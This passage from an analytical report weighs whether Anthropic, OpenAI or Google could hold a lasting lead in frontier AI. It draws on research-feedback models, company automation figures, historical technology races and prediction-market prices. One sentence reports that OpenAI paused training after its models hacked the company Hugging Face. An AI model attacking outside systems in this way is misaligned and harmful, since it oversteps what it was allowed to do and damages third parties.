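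(The end of the example isn't realistic. Speed doubles after 9 months, doubles again after 13 and becomes infinite after 17, whereas real research would run short of chips and experiments. The condition for a growing gap doesn't depend on that ending.)

The result depends heavily on how fast knowledge spreads. If spillover halves the gap every 3 months, the leader must reach four times normal speed before the gap grows. If it halves the gap every 12 months, the gap grows from the start. If copying speeds up in step with research, c rises as fast as s′(x), and the gap never grows in this example.

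Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still do them in much the same way. That seems right for knowledge that spreads when staff change jobs, but less convincing for reverse-engineering a rival's product, which is itself research that the follower's AI systems can help with.

### When the leader has more than a head start

The two developers compared so far differ only in when they started. If the leader also has more compute, it can do research faster at every stage, so the other falls further behind in time as well as in capability.

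Suppose two firms start 2027 level and no knowledge spills over between them. For one to be six months ahead on 31 December, it must reach by the end of June what its rival reaches at the end of December, so it has to make the same progress twice as fast. With a one-month head start, it would need to be about 1.7 times as fast. These figures hold whether or not AI systems are speeding up research for both firms.

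A more ordinary advantage would leave the leader well short of a large lead. A leader whose research is 20% faster gains about two months a year on its rival if the rival learns nothing from it. If spillover alone would halve the gap every six months, the lead levels off at about six weeks, when the rival learns as much from the leader each month as it loses by being slower. To stay six months ahead with the same spillover, the leader would have to do research more than three times as fast as its rival could on its own.

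Anthropic's compute commitments are about 20% larger than OpenAI's, but they should give it less than a 20% advantage in research speed, because chips are only one input to research.

The advantage could grow because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and describes it as plainly under way at individual AI firms. Unlike the research loop, it also takes revenue from rivals, as customers switch to the better model. But new capacity takes so long to arrive that revenue won in the summer of 2027 would probably affect the models of 2028 more than those of 2027.

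A developer can also protect a lead by keeping its best model private. Rivals that can't buy access to the model can't train on its outputs or use it for coding and experiments. But the developer gives up sales of that model, which would pay for compute.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Anthropic's own ECI figures implied more than eight months of progress in two months, but *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two reasons to doubt this. Mythos may belong to a new, larger class of models, in which case the jump may not repeat. Anthropic may also tune harder for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate the score.

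If feedback were already strong, a developer with such a model should have pulled further ahead over the summer. That didn't happen in public, where Anthropic led the ECI only narrowly and lost first place to OpenAI in September. This is one case, and OpenAI had unreleased models of its own, but it is some evidence against the idea that a few months with the best internal model are enough to start a runaway lead.

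### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index classifies the company's AI research and development by how much of the work AI does, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

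Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index, with outsiders checking it.

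OpenAI uses a different measure. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI paused training in August after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That pause also interrupted the feedback. Further pauses could slow the leader most if its models are the most dangerous.

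The table collects the main figures, all of which come from the companies themselves.

| Developer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Share of code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% in September |
| Anthropic | Code contributed per engineer per day | July–September average more than 45 times that of 2024 |
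| Anthropic | Value of internal Claude use at customer prices | Up more than 250-fold from January to September |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that internal coding agents and assistants use | Up 100-fold in the six months to July |
| OpenAI | Its own "automated research intern" milestone | Reached by September |

These figures measure how much AI the companies use, how much code it writes or what it can do, not how much it speeds up research. No two of them measure the same thing, so they can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research.

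The share of research work that AI does doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If AI instantly did the 26% of work that it leads, and the other 74% went no faster than before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If AI instantly did everything at AL3 or above, leaving 10% or less at its old speed, research would go at least ten times as fast. The real speed-up is somewhere between, and the index doesn't show where. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, also objects that the share of work AI does ignores how AI changes the work a company takes on, since engineers run experiments and write tools that they would never have bothered with if they had to write the code by hand.

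Anthropic's own staff data suggest that people are now the bottleneck. By August, the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian article on the same study, reports that reading everything Claude produced would have taken some teams more than half the working week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes human code review as the new constraint.

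A leading developer could avoid this limit by letting agents work without waiting for approval. That would require more reliance on agents than Anthropic's figures show so far, and OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face might make the developer reluctant to try it.

Companies' judgements of what their models can do in research also rest on thin evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

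Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up a company's research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital instead of people. Figures like these from several companies, using the same definitions, would show whether one company's research was accelerating faster than the others'.

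For now, the best check on whether AI-led research is speeding up progress is whether the frontier is advancing faster. Until early September, it wasn't noticeably faster. GPT-6 Astra arrived almost exactly on the ECI trend, although Claude was by then leading a quarter of Anthropic's research. The scores reported for November are well above the trend and could be an early sign of acceleration, if Epoch's new statistical method doesn't explain them. Even then, Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, so both would have sped up.

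### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much a better model would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the better model has to speed up research by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

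The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from the relation between ECI scores and training compute, and it implies that gaining one ECI point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. Progress therefore keeps accelerating on its own only if each extra point makes the developer's research at least 15% more productive.

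Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

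Even 9% is probably too high. It relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Total research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because experiments need compute as well as people.

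On this estimate, AI offsets part of the growing difficulty of research, and developers need more staff and chips to offset the rest. In the small model, a developer with fixed staff and chips would slow down as it advanced, so s′(x) would be negative and a lead would shrink even without spillover.

The calculation's weakness is that it averages over a year and a half in which the effect was clearly growing. The first coding agents helped much less per point than the latest models do, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon. Anthropic's figures for the summer, which came after the fourfold estimate, suggest that it may be, though a 45-fold increase in code does not mean a 45-fold increase in useful research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's count of merged lines per engineer per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the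 second quarter of 2026. Either output jumped again within a few months or the 45-fold and eightfold figures were counted differently.

Chips also limit the overall effect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another 2025 paper from Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. AI-led research directly speeds up only the software half. If the compute half continues at its old pace, software research must go three times as fast to double the pace of total progress. In the example above, the gap began to grow at that doubled pace.

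Some accelerations may also be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a piece of code run faster. Code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency, and after that the rest of the problem limits progress. A leader might therefore jump ahead and then stall while its rivals make the same jump with their own agents. A release before they catch up could still open a large public gap for a few weeks, as o1 did in December 2024.

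### How knowledge reaches rivals

Spillover is hard to measure, because a rival that catches up may have copied the leader or found the same method independently. The months after GPT-4's release give a rough idea of the combined effect. OpenAI's lead over the best rival model fell from 16.5 ECI points in March 2023 to 5.1 in August, halving about every three months. At the frontier's average pace at the time, the rivals' own research would explain only about 2.5 of the 11.4 points they gained. Learning from OpenAI probably explains some of the rest. But OpenAI released nothing much better during those months, so its public lead shrank faster than its real one. The gap then stayed the same for half a year. A halving time of six months, as in the example, therefore seems at least as reasonable a guess as three.

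Reasoning models spread quickly as well. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models from users, which made them harder to imitate, but DeepSeek still released R1 about four months after the first o1 model. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even without those outputs, competitors could see from o1 that long reasoning worked, and knowing which approach works avoids many failed experiments. DeepSeek published R1's trained parameters and described its method, so other developers no longer had to guess how to train a reasoning model.

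Staff who leave to join or start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, can pass on what a company never publishes, including which experiments failed. They can't bring their old employer's chips or data, so their knowledge is most useful to companies that already have plenty of both, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do.

Stealing a model could close a gap faster than anything else, but the gap might soon reopen. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. But a thief with enough chips could run a finished model at once. The thief could also use it for AI research, but wouldn't have the people, training data or compute that the leader would use to build the next model.

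Followers may catch up more slowly in 2027 than they did from 2023 to 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other on Arena in March 2026, but the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown to 3.3%, from 0.5% in August 2024. Advances would spread to followers even more slowly if developers published less and kept their strongest models for internal use.

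## Leads in earlier technology races

How fast a company's research goes depends partly on how hard it chooses to compete. In economic theory, a leader may outspend its rivals until they give up, or it may relax while a follower works harder and overtakes it. In long-run data on established markets, leaders lost first place at a rate of only about 2% to 9% a year, but those leads were in sales, and technical leads are probably less secure.

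### When a small head start decides the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms racing for a single patent. Each firm pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and its monthly chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. A firm can expect to profit if it does the research alone, but if both firms keep going until one succeeds, both should expect to lose money. Under these assumptions, if one firm starts even a day earlier, its rival never enters.

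The proof works backwards. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the one that started earlier always has more. It will be the first to reach the point where research is profitable even against a rival that never quits. From then on it is certain to continue, and its rival, which hasn't reached that point, can expect only losses and should stop. A rival that foresees this has no reason to spend anything at the start. It could still make the discovery first by luck, but that chance is too small to cover its costs.

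The result depends on the follower having no way to become the favourite. If the research has two stages, a follower that gets lucky in the first can move ahead, so competing may be worthwhile. Secrecy can also give a follower reason to compete. In another version of the model, each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can advance one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. Firms that are level both sprint once the finish is close enough, and a firm two or more steps behind gives up. A firm one step behind sometimes sprints, hoping that the leader is advancing only one step.

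Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patent is worth 13, a sprint costs 2, the leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is four. If the follower sprints two steps while the leader takes one, they are level with two steps to go. Each then has half a chance of winning and will pay for one more sprint, so that position is worth 13/2 − 2 = 4.5 to each. The follower will pay 2 to reach it only if the leader goes slowly at least 2 ÷ 4.5 = 44% of the time, and in equilibrium the leader goes slowly that often. With a patent worth 26, the figure falls to 18%, so a bigger prize forces the leader to sprint more often.

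Frontier AI developers also learn about each other's progress late, since a rival's best model may stay unreleased for months. In Fudenberg and colleagues' race model, a delay like this keeps close followers in the race, and halving it also halves how far behind a follower can be and still compete.

An AI developer in second place still sells its model, and the next generation gives it another chance, so it has much less reason to quit than a company that falls behind in a race for a single patent. Meta kept investing when it was almost two years behind, and it closed most of the gap. But Meta could pay for this from advertising, and a developer that depends on investors would find it harder to stay in the race from that far behind.

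### Who has more to gain

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked which of two firms works harder in a contest that continues indefinitely. Much depends on the profits that the two earn together. Let L be the leader's profit, F the follower's, and N the profit of each firm when they are level. If the follower catches up, the leader loses L − N and the follower gains N − F. The leader has more at stake when

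L − N > N − F, or equivalently L + F > 2N

Suppose the leader earns 10 and the follower earns 1. If level firms undercut each other's prices and earn only 4 each, the leader loses 6 and the follower gains 3 if the follower catches up, so the leader should try harder and the gap should tend to grow. If level firms earn 6 each, the leader stands to lose 4 and the follower to gain 5, so the follower should try harder.

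Budd and colleagues found that the contest tends to move towards whichever state gives the two firms the larger joint payoff. That payoff includes the cost of their effort, which complicates the prediction. In their simulations, the firm that is behind can work harder than the leader even when every other effect favours the leader.

OpenAI's price cuts and Alibaba's low prices suggest that AI developers of similar quality lose some of their profits to price competition. If so, a leader would have more at stake than a follower. This is uncertain because, since early 2024, no developer has been far enough ahead for long enough to show what a clear leader could earn.

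Easy imitation can remove a leader's incentive to do research. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) assumes that a firm can never be more than one step ahead, because whenever the leader takes another step, the follower automatically gets the technology the leader has just replaced. The leader then gains nothing from more research and does none, while the follower works to catch up. Firms that are level do research to get ahead of each other. Tougher price competition lowers the profits of level firms, which makes them try harder to get ahead but gives a follower less reason to catch up. In frontier AI, imitation takes months, so a leader still gains from its next step.

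A model must also let past research affect a firm's chance of success, or no firm can be behind. In many earlier models, that chance depended only on the firm's current spending. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let firms build up knowledge and found that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up.

A follower can also lose ground by choosing a different kind of research. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that each put in a fixed amount of effort and choose between research paths. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together, and the follower can't catch up. The follower therefore sometimes takes a slightly less promising path, and on average falls further behind. This result holds only when the paths are almost equally good, because both firms take a path that is much better.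 That fits how quickly rivals adopted training for long reasoning, which they did within months of OpenAI's o1.

### Disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk-drive firms behind the technical leader innovated more than the leader did, after accounting for technological opportunity, limits on financing, and firms entering or leaving the industry. Lasting technical leads are less likely when followers innovate more. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. In both cases a firm has less reason to react to any particular rival, so the weaker pattern supports the idea that rivalry drove the innovation.

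*Is AI like disk drives*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a follower has more incentive than the leader to build a denser drive, because the follower can take customers from everyone while the leader mostly keeps customers it already has. According to a reply, followers that are far behind tend to give up, so small gaps should produce close races and large gaps something like a monopoly, but it is hard to tell how large a gap must be for that to happen.

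Established firms may also delay innovation to protect their existing products. The Yale economist Igami studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established makers had a large cost advantage over new entrants and strong reasons to move first, but they adopted new technology later. The fear of taking sales from their own older drives explains at least 51% of that delay.

Like the disk-drive industry, frontier AI has frequent product generations and measurable technical progress. But an AI developer can replace a model it serves online almost at once, with no unsold stock, so it has less reason to protect an old product. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own leading model on the ECI. The finding that leaders innovate less may therefore apply only weakly to AI.

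Even in disk drives, followers could innovate more than leaders without the lead changing often. *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) notes that Lerner and similar studies don't test whether a firm that innovates in one period is more likely to innovate in the next. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* finds support for a racing model in data from the same industry between 1977 and 1997. In that model, leaders tend to stay ahead within a mature product generation, while small firms sell their own innovations when they pioneer a new generation. A challenger in AI may likewise have its best chance when the training method changes.

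### Market leaders in Japan

Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, measured how often market leaders lost first place. He collected yearly market shares in 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, cash registers and photocopiers, between 1974 and 1999. Only one merger involved leading firms, so changes in rank mostly reflect competition. He took each industry's two largest firms in the fifth year of the data and recorded when the smaller first overtook the larger.

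| Years later | Leaders overtaken, out of 45 | Number expected from random changes | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 2.5% |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 2% |

The equivalent rate is the constant yearly chance that would produce the same total. The actual rate fell from 9% in the first year to about 3% a year over the next four and 0.6% a year over the following ten. Leaders with narrow leads tend to lose them early, so those still in front after five years mostly have wide leads.

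The third column comes from a simulation in which market shares change at random, by amounts typical of each industry. Sutton included it because even random movement keeps one firm in front for a surprisingly long time. In a long coin-tossing game between two players, there is a 59% chance that one of them leads for at least 80% of the game. A long spell in first place, such as OpenAI's 80% share of days at the top of the ECI, is therefore not enough to show that the leader has any lasting advantage.

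The Japanese leaders lasted only slightly longer than random movement would predict. After 15 years, the count of 11 was within the simulation's 95% interval of 9.4 to 18.9. Another test gave stronger evidence. In 18 industries, the top two firms had swapped places early enough for Sutton to divide the remaining years in half. Random movement would produce another swap during the second half in nine of those industries, but only five had one. A result that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. In the published version of the study, Sutton (2007) concludes only that at least some industries favour longer leadership than the random model predicts.

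*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) found that Japanese market leaders kept their position for an average of 20 years from 1975, equivalent to a loss rate of about 5% a year. Leadership lasted longer in capital-intensive industries and was less secure in research-intensive ones. Frontier AI is both capital-intensive and research-intensive, so the study doesn't show whether AI leaders should keep their position for more or less time than average.

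New products did not always change the market leader. Cash register firms repeatedly overtook each other as the technology moved from free-standing machines to electronic ones and then to linked computers. Margarine makers also introduced new varieties constantly, but they copied each other's successes immediately and their market shares hardly moved. Easy imitation can thus protect a market leader, because the leader can copy a challenger's improvement before losing many customers. Imitation also shortens technical leads, so it can make a company's sales more secure but its model's rank less secure.

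### Google Search and Intel

Google Search is a clear example of a lasting lead. In August 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The court found that Google's share of American searches rose from about 80% in 2009 to almost 90% in 2020, despite competition from Microsoft's Bing. Having more users gave Google more data on which results people chose, which helped it improve the service. Google also paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

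Running a search engine and building a frontier model both have large fixed costs, but having more users seems to help much less in AI than in search. ChatGPT has the largest audience of any chatbot, yet Google and Anthropic have led OpenAI in Arena's user votes. Businesses can also switch models more easily than Bing could obtain Google's data. Default settings may still protect sales of consumer chatbots, but they can't improve the underlying models' benchmark scores.

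Intel lost a technical lead that had looked secure. It began selling chips with three-dimensional transistors, called FinFETs, in 2012, about three years before its rivals TSMC and Samsung produced them in volume. Intel had planned its 10-nanometre generation for about 2016, but didn't make those chips in large volume until 2019. TSMC began volume production with a comparable process in 2018. Intel had tried to shrink its circuits aggressively with existing manufacturing equipment, and the process produced too many faulty chips.

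Chip making resembles frontier AI in its enormous fixed costs, regular generations and shared suppliers. TSMC could buy advanced manufacturing machines from the same companies as Intel, just as competing AI developers can buy Nvidia's chips. One failed generation turned Intel's three-year lead into a deficit, and an AI developer could lose its lead the same way. An AI developer should recover faster, because it can train another model within months, while a new chip process takes years. AI methods are also easier to imitate than chip processes.

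### Which past races to count

Any base rate from these cases depends on which races count as comparable to frontier AI, a difficulty forecasters call the reference-class problem. Sutton warns that an average across industries is highly sensitive to which ones are included. His own data cover only industries with consistent records for more than two decades. This leaves out markets that appeared, disappeared or changed radically during that time, where leaders probably lost their place more often.

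Single cases are an even less reliable guide to how often leaders are displaced, because people remember them for how they ended. Google's record since 2009 gives a displacement rate of zero. Intel's record gives one loss in six years, or about 17% a year, if the count starts with its FinFET transistors in 2012. Starting in 2007, when Intel was the first to sell chips with an earlier transistor redesign, gives one loss in 11 years, or 9% a year.

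How often researchers check also affects how stable leadership appears, because a company can lose the lead and regain it between checks. The business magazine strategy+business describes a study of leading companies across product categories, in which the same company led at both ends of 66% of multi-year intervals. If the intervals were five years long, that would mean about an 8% chance of losing the lead each year; if they were 20 years long, about 2%. But when the researchers examined quarterly data from 2003 to 2008, they found that hundreds of companies had temporarily lost first place.

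Market share also shifts slowly after a technical lead changes hands. Intel still sold most of the world's PC processors for years after TSMC passed it in manufacturing. The rate at which market leaders are overtaken is therefore more relevant to which AI company will have the most revenue in 2027 than to which will have the best model. Even for revenue, that rate may be too low, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, only a few years after the market began.

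Counting generations instead of years makes the technical comparison fairer. Intel moved to a new process four times between 2007 and 2018 and lost the lead once, a rate of 25% per generation. The leading model on the ECI changed 17 times up to June 2026, and in nine of those changes (53%) the new leader came from a different company. AI leaders were therefore about twice as likely as Intel to lose the lead in each generation. The difference per year is much larger, because the ECI's displacement rate of 21% a month would give a leader a 94% chance of losing first place at some point in a year.

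These cases suggest that the largest seller in an established market is displaced at a rate of 2% to 9% a year, and the upper end is the better starting point for a young industry that depends on research. The only yearly figures here for a technical leader are Intel's 9% to 17%. They are based on a single loss in an industry where new generations arrive much more slowly, so they are better treated as a lower limit for frontier AI.

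## What prediction markets and experts expect

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi offer contracts on which company or model will be the "best AI". For November, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of being first on Arena's text leaderboard at a set hour. That forecast did not cover which company would have the most capable model or how far ahead it would be.

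### What the contracts pay for

Both exchanges settle their monthly contracts on a single check of the Arena leaderboard, with its correction for writing style switched off. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi will check at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December and Polymarket at noon, so a change of leader between those times could affect only Polymarket's result. Polymarket's contract is on companies, so a bet on Google pays out if any Google model ranks first. Kalshi's is on named models, so a buyer of Gemini 4 Carbon loses if Gemini 4 Neon overtakes it.

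Both exchanges have listed contracts on companies and on named models. Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* gives the rules for Kalshi's year-end contract on companies, and Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows a Polymarket contract on named models.

Kalshi's contracts on which model will come first can all expire worthless. This happened in July, September and October 2026, when Kalshi had not listed the model that came first. Adding up the contract prices for Anthropic's listed models therefore understates Anthropic's chance of coming first, because it leaves out any Anthropic model that Kalshi hasn't listed.

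Ties matter more than they might seem to because several models can share first rank. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms of the monthly contract, uses a column called Rank (UB). Arena gives each score an interval, and a model's rank in this column is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If models tie for first, Kalshi picks the one with the highest score. Under Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie on rank would have paid nobody. On Polymarket, alphabetical order settles an exact tie, so Google would beat xAI, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

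What a price means depends most on the choice of leaderboard. In mid-October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of leading Arena that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at or near the top of the ECI at the time. The traders were right about Arena, but their odds were almost no guide to OpenAI's chance of having the strongest model on difficult tests.

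Buyers faced the same trap when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. That day, Goldman (2025), in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*, asked whether the company could become the undisputed leader again, and for how long. Technology analyst Evans wrote that GPT-5 put OpenAI back on top of the benchmarks but was not a step change in capability. But Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* explains that Polymarket's August contract depended on the Arena score with style correction off, and Google won that contract.

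### Prices for the end of 2026

Traders have changed their favourite for the end of 2026 at least once. The Kalshi prices below come from Solflare, PredictMarketCap (2026), Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* and *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) in the Brazilian sports paper Lance!. The Polymarket prices come from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* and Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. A dash means the page gives no price.

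| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Kalshi | – | 51% | – | 24% |
| 24 March | Kalshi | 48% | – | – | – |
| 3 April | Kalshi | 51% | 26% | 15% | – |
| 13 May | Kalshi | 59% | 19% | 18% | 7% |
| 14 June | Polymarket | 67% | 15% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 29 July | Polymarket | – | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| 14 August | Kalshi | 66% | – | 14.5% | 9% |

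Anthropic's rise began with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. According to Octagon AI, Anthropic's price jumped from 43% to 85% on 6 February. That must have been on a contract with a nearer deadline, because a day later Octagon AI still had Google as the year-end favourite at 48%. A release can greatly change the forecast for the end of the month while barely affecting the one for December.

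By mid-August, the prices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI totaled about 90%, which left roughly 10% for everyone else, including Google. Google then released the Gemini 4 models, and October's contract resolved in its favor. If Google is still first on 31 December, January's prices will have been a better forecast than August's, even though traders in August had seven more months of evidence. That wouldn't prove the August prices were unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

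The August prices are out of date because they came before Gemini 4. For December, DeFi Rate lists Carbon as the favourite on Kalshi but gives no price, and Polymarket had not yet opened its contract. Arena's own record is a reasonable substitute for market prices. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the company that was first at one month-end was also first at the next in 12 of 14 cases, or 86%. Google's lead of at least 16 points in late November justifies a slightly higher estimate for December, but not a much higher one, because there could be another release that month.

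DeFi Rate's coverage of the two exchanges mentions no contract for a date in 2027, so the closest substitute is how the odds change for later dates. On 24 March, traders gave Anthropic a 97% chance of being first at the end of that month and 57% at the end of June on Polymarket, and 48% at the end of December on Kalshi. They seem to have expected most of the advantage of already being first to disappear within about three months. After that, the price reflects a general view of the company more than its current rank. If that is right, Google's first place in November considerably improves its chances of leading in January 2027 but has little effect on its chances for the summer.

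### Being first once is easier than being first at the end

Some contracts pay if a company reaches first place at any time before a deadline. In mid-May, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had Google at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%. Three days earlier, Kalshi's prices for the same companies to be first at year-end were 19%, 18% and 7%. Traders therefore gave Google about four times as high a chance of being first at some point as of being first at year-end. Google did reach first place in the autumn.

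Kalshi's version of this contract, *TOPAI*, is stricter. A company's model has to be first at 10 a.m. on some day before the deadline, and a tie doesn't count. Because of how Arena calculates rank, the company must lead by more than the uncertainty in the votes. On 10 June, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, traders gave OpenAI a 51% chance of doing this in 2026, Meta 28% and xAI 23%. In January, they had given xAI 65%.

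### How much money stands behind a price

A market price of 67% can reflect the views of thousands of traders or only a handful. Polymarket's year-end contract had a total trading volume of $11,618 by 14 June, including $726 in Google's shares. Its contract for the end of June drew $22.3 million. In late July, OpenAI's year-end shares had a total volume of $194, and shares for two placeholder companies were priced at 50 cents each although none had been traded.

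Kalshi's year-end contract is a much better source, with more than $8.7 million traded by mid-August. Trading in the monthly contracts has fallen, though. Polymarket's volume fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026, and Kalshi's volume in named models fell from $3.2 million in February to under $100,000 in October.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column from January 2026 is optimistic about busy markets. It argues that the several thousand people who had invested $6 million in a question on Iranian politics had probably found the most accurate probability that existing knowledge allowed. Kalshi's year-end contract is about that size. Polymarket's is hundreds of times smaller, so the argument doesn't apply to it, and one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved some of its prices.

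The column also argues that insider trading harms other traders but makes prices more accurate. This matters for AI because a company's staff know what it has finished but not yet released. Kalshi forbids trading on material non-public information, and Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. If those bans work, the prices leave out some of the best evidence about the next leader.

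### How accurate the prices have been

A Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table applies the formula to the favourite's price in five contracts that have since settled. The April price is from the related markets listed in Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1525 Math Arena Score by December 31*.

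| Date of price (2026) | Contract | Favourite | Price | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | End of January | Google | 97% | Won | 0.001 |
| 24 March | End of March | Anthropic | 96.9% | Won | 0.001 |
| 25 April | End of April | Anthropic | 89% | Won | 0.012 |
| 13 October | End of October | Google | 70% | Won | 0.090 |
| 24 March | End of June | Anthropic | 56.7% | Won | 0.187 |

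The average score is 0.058, close to a perfect 0, but four of the five prices date from less than three weeks before the check, when the leader usually stays in front. Always giving 100% to the company already in first place would apparently have scored 0 on the same contracts. The sample contains no upsets, so it can't show whether traders predict them.

The one forecast made three months ahead is also less reliable than its price suggests. On 24 March, the June contract's prices for the four leading companies added up to 116%, but probabilities can't total more than 100% when only one company can win. Scaling the prices down to total 100% lowers Anthropic's figure to 49% and raises the average score for the five contracts to 0.073.

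Longer forecasts have a worse record. When Kalshi opened its contract for the end of 2025 in November 2024, traders broadly agreed that ChatGPT would win, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. For two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI was the favourite at 35%. Google won. One contract is too little to measure accuracy, but this one gives little reason to rely on a price from December 2026 to forecast December 2027.

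### Traders against a panel on coding

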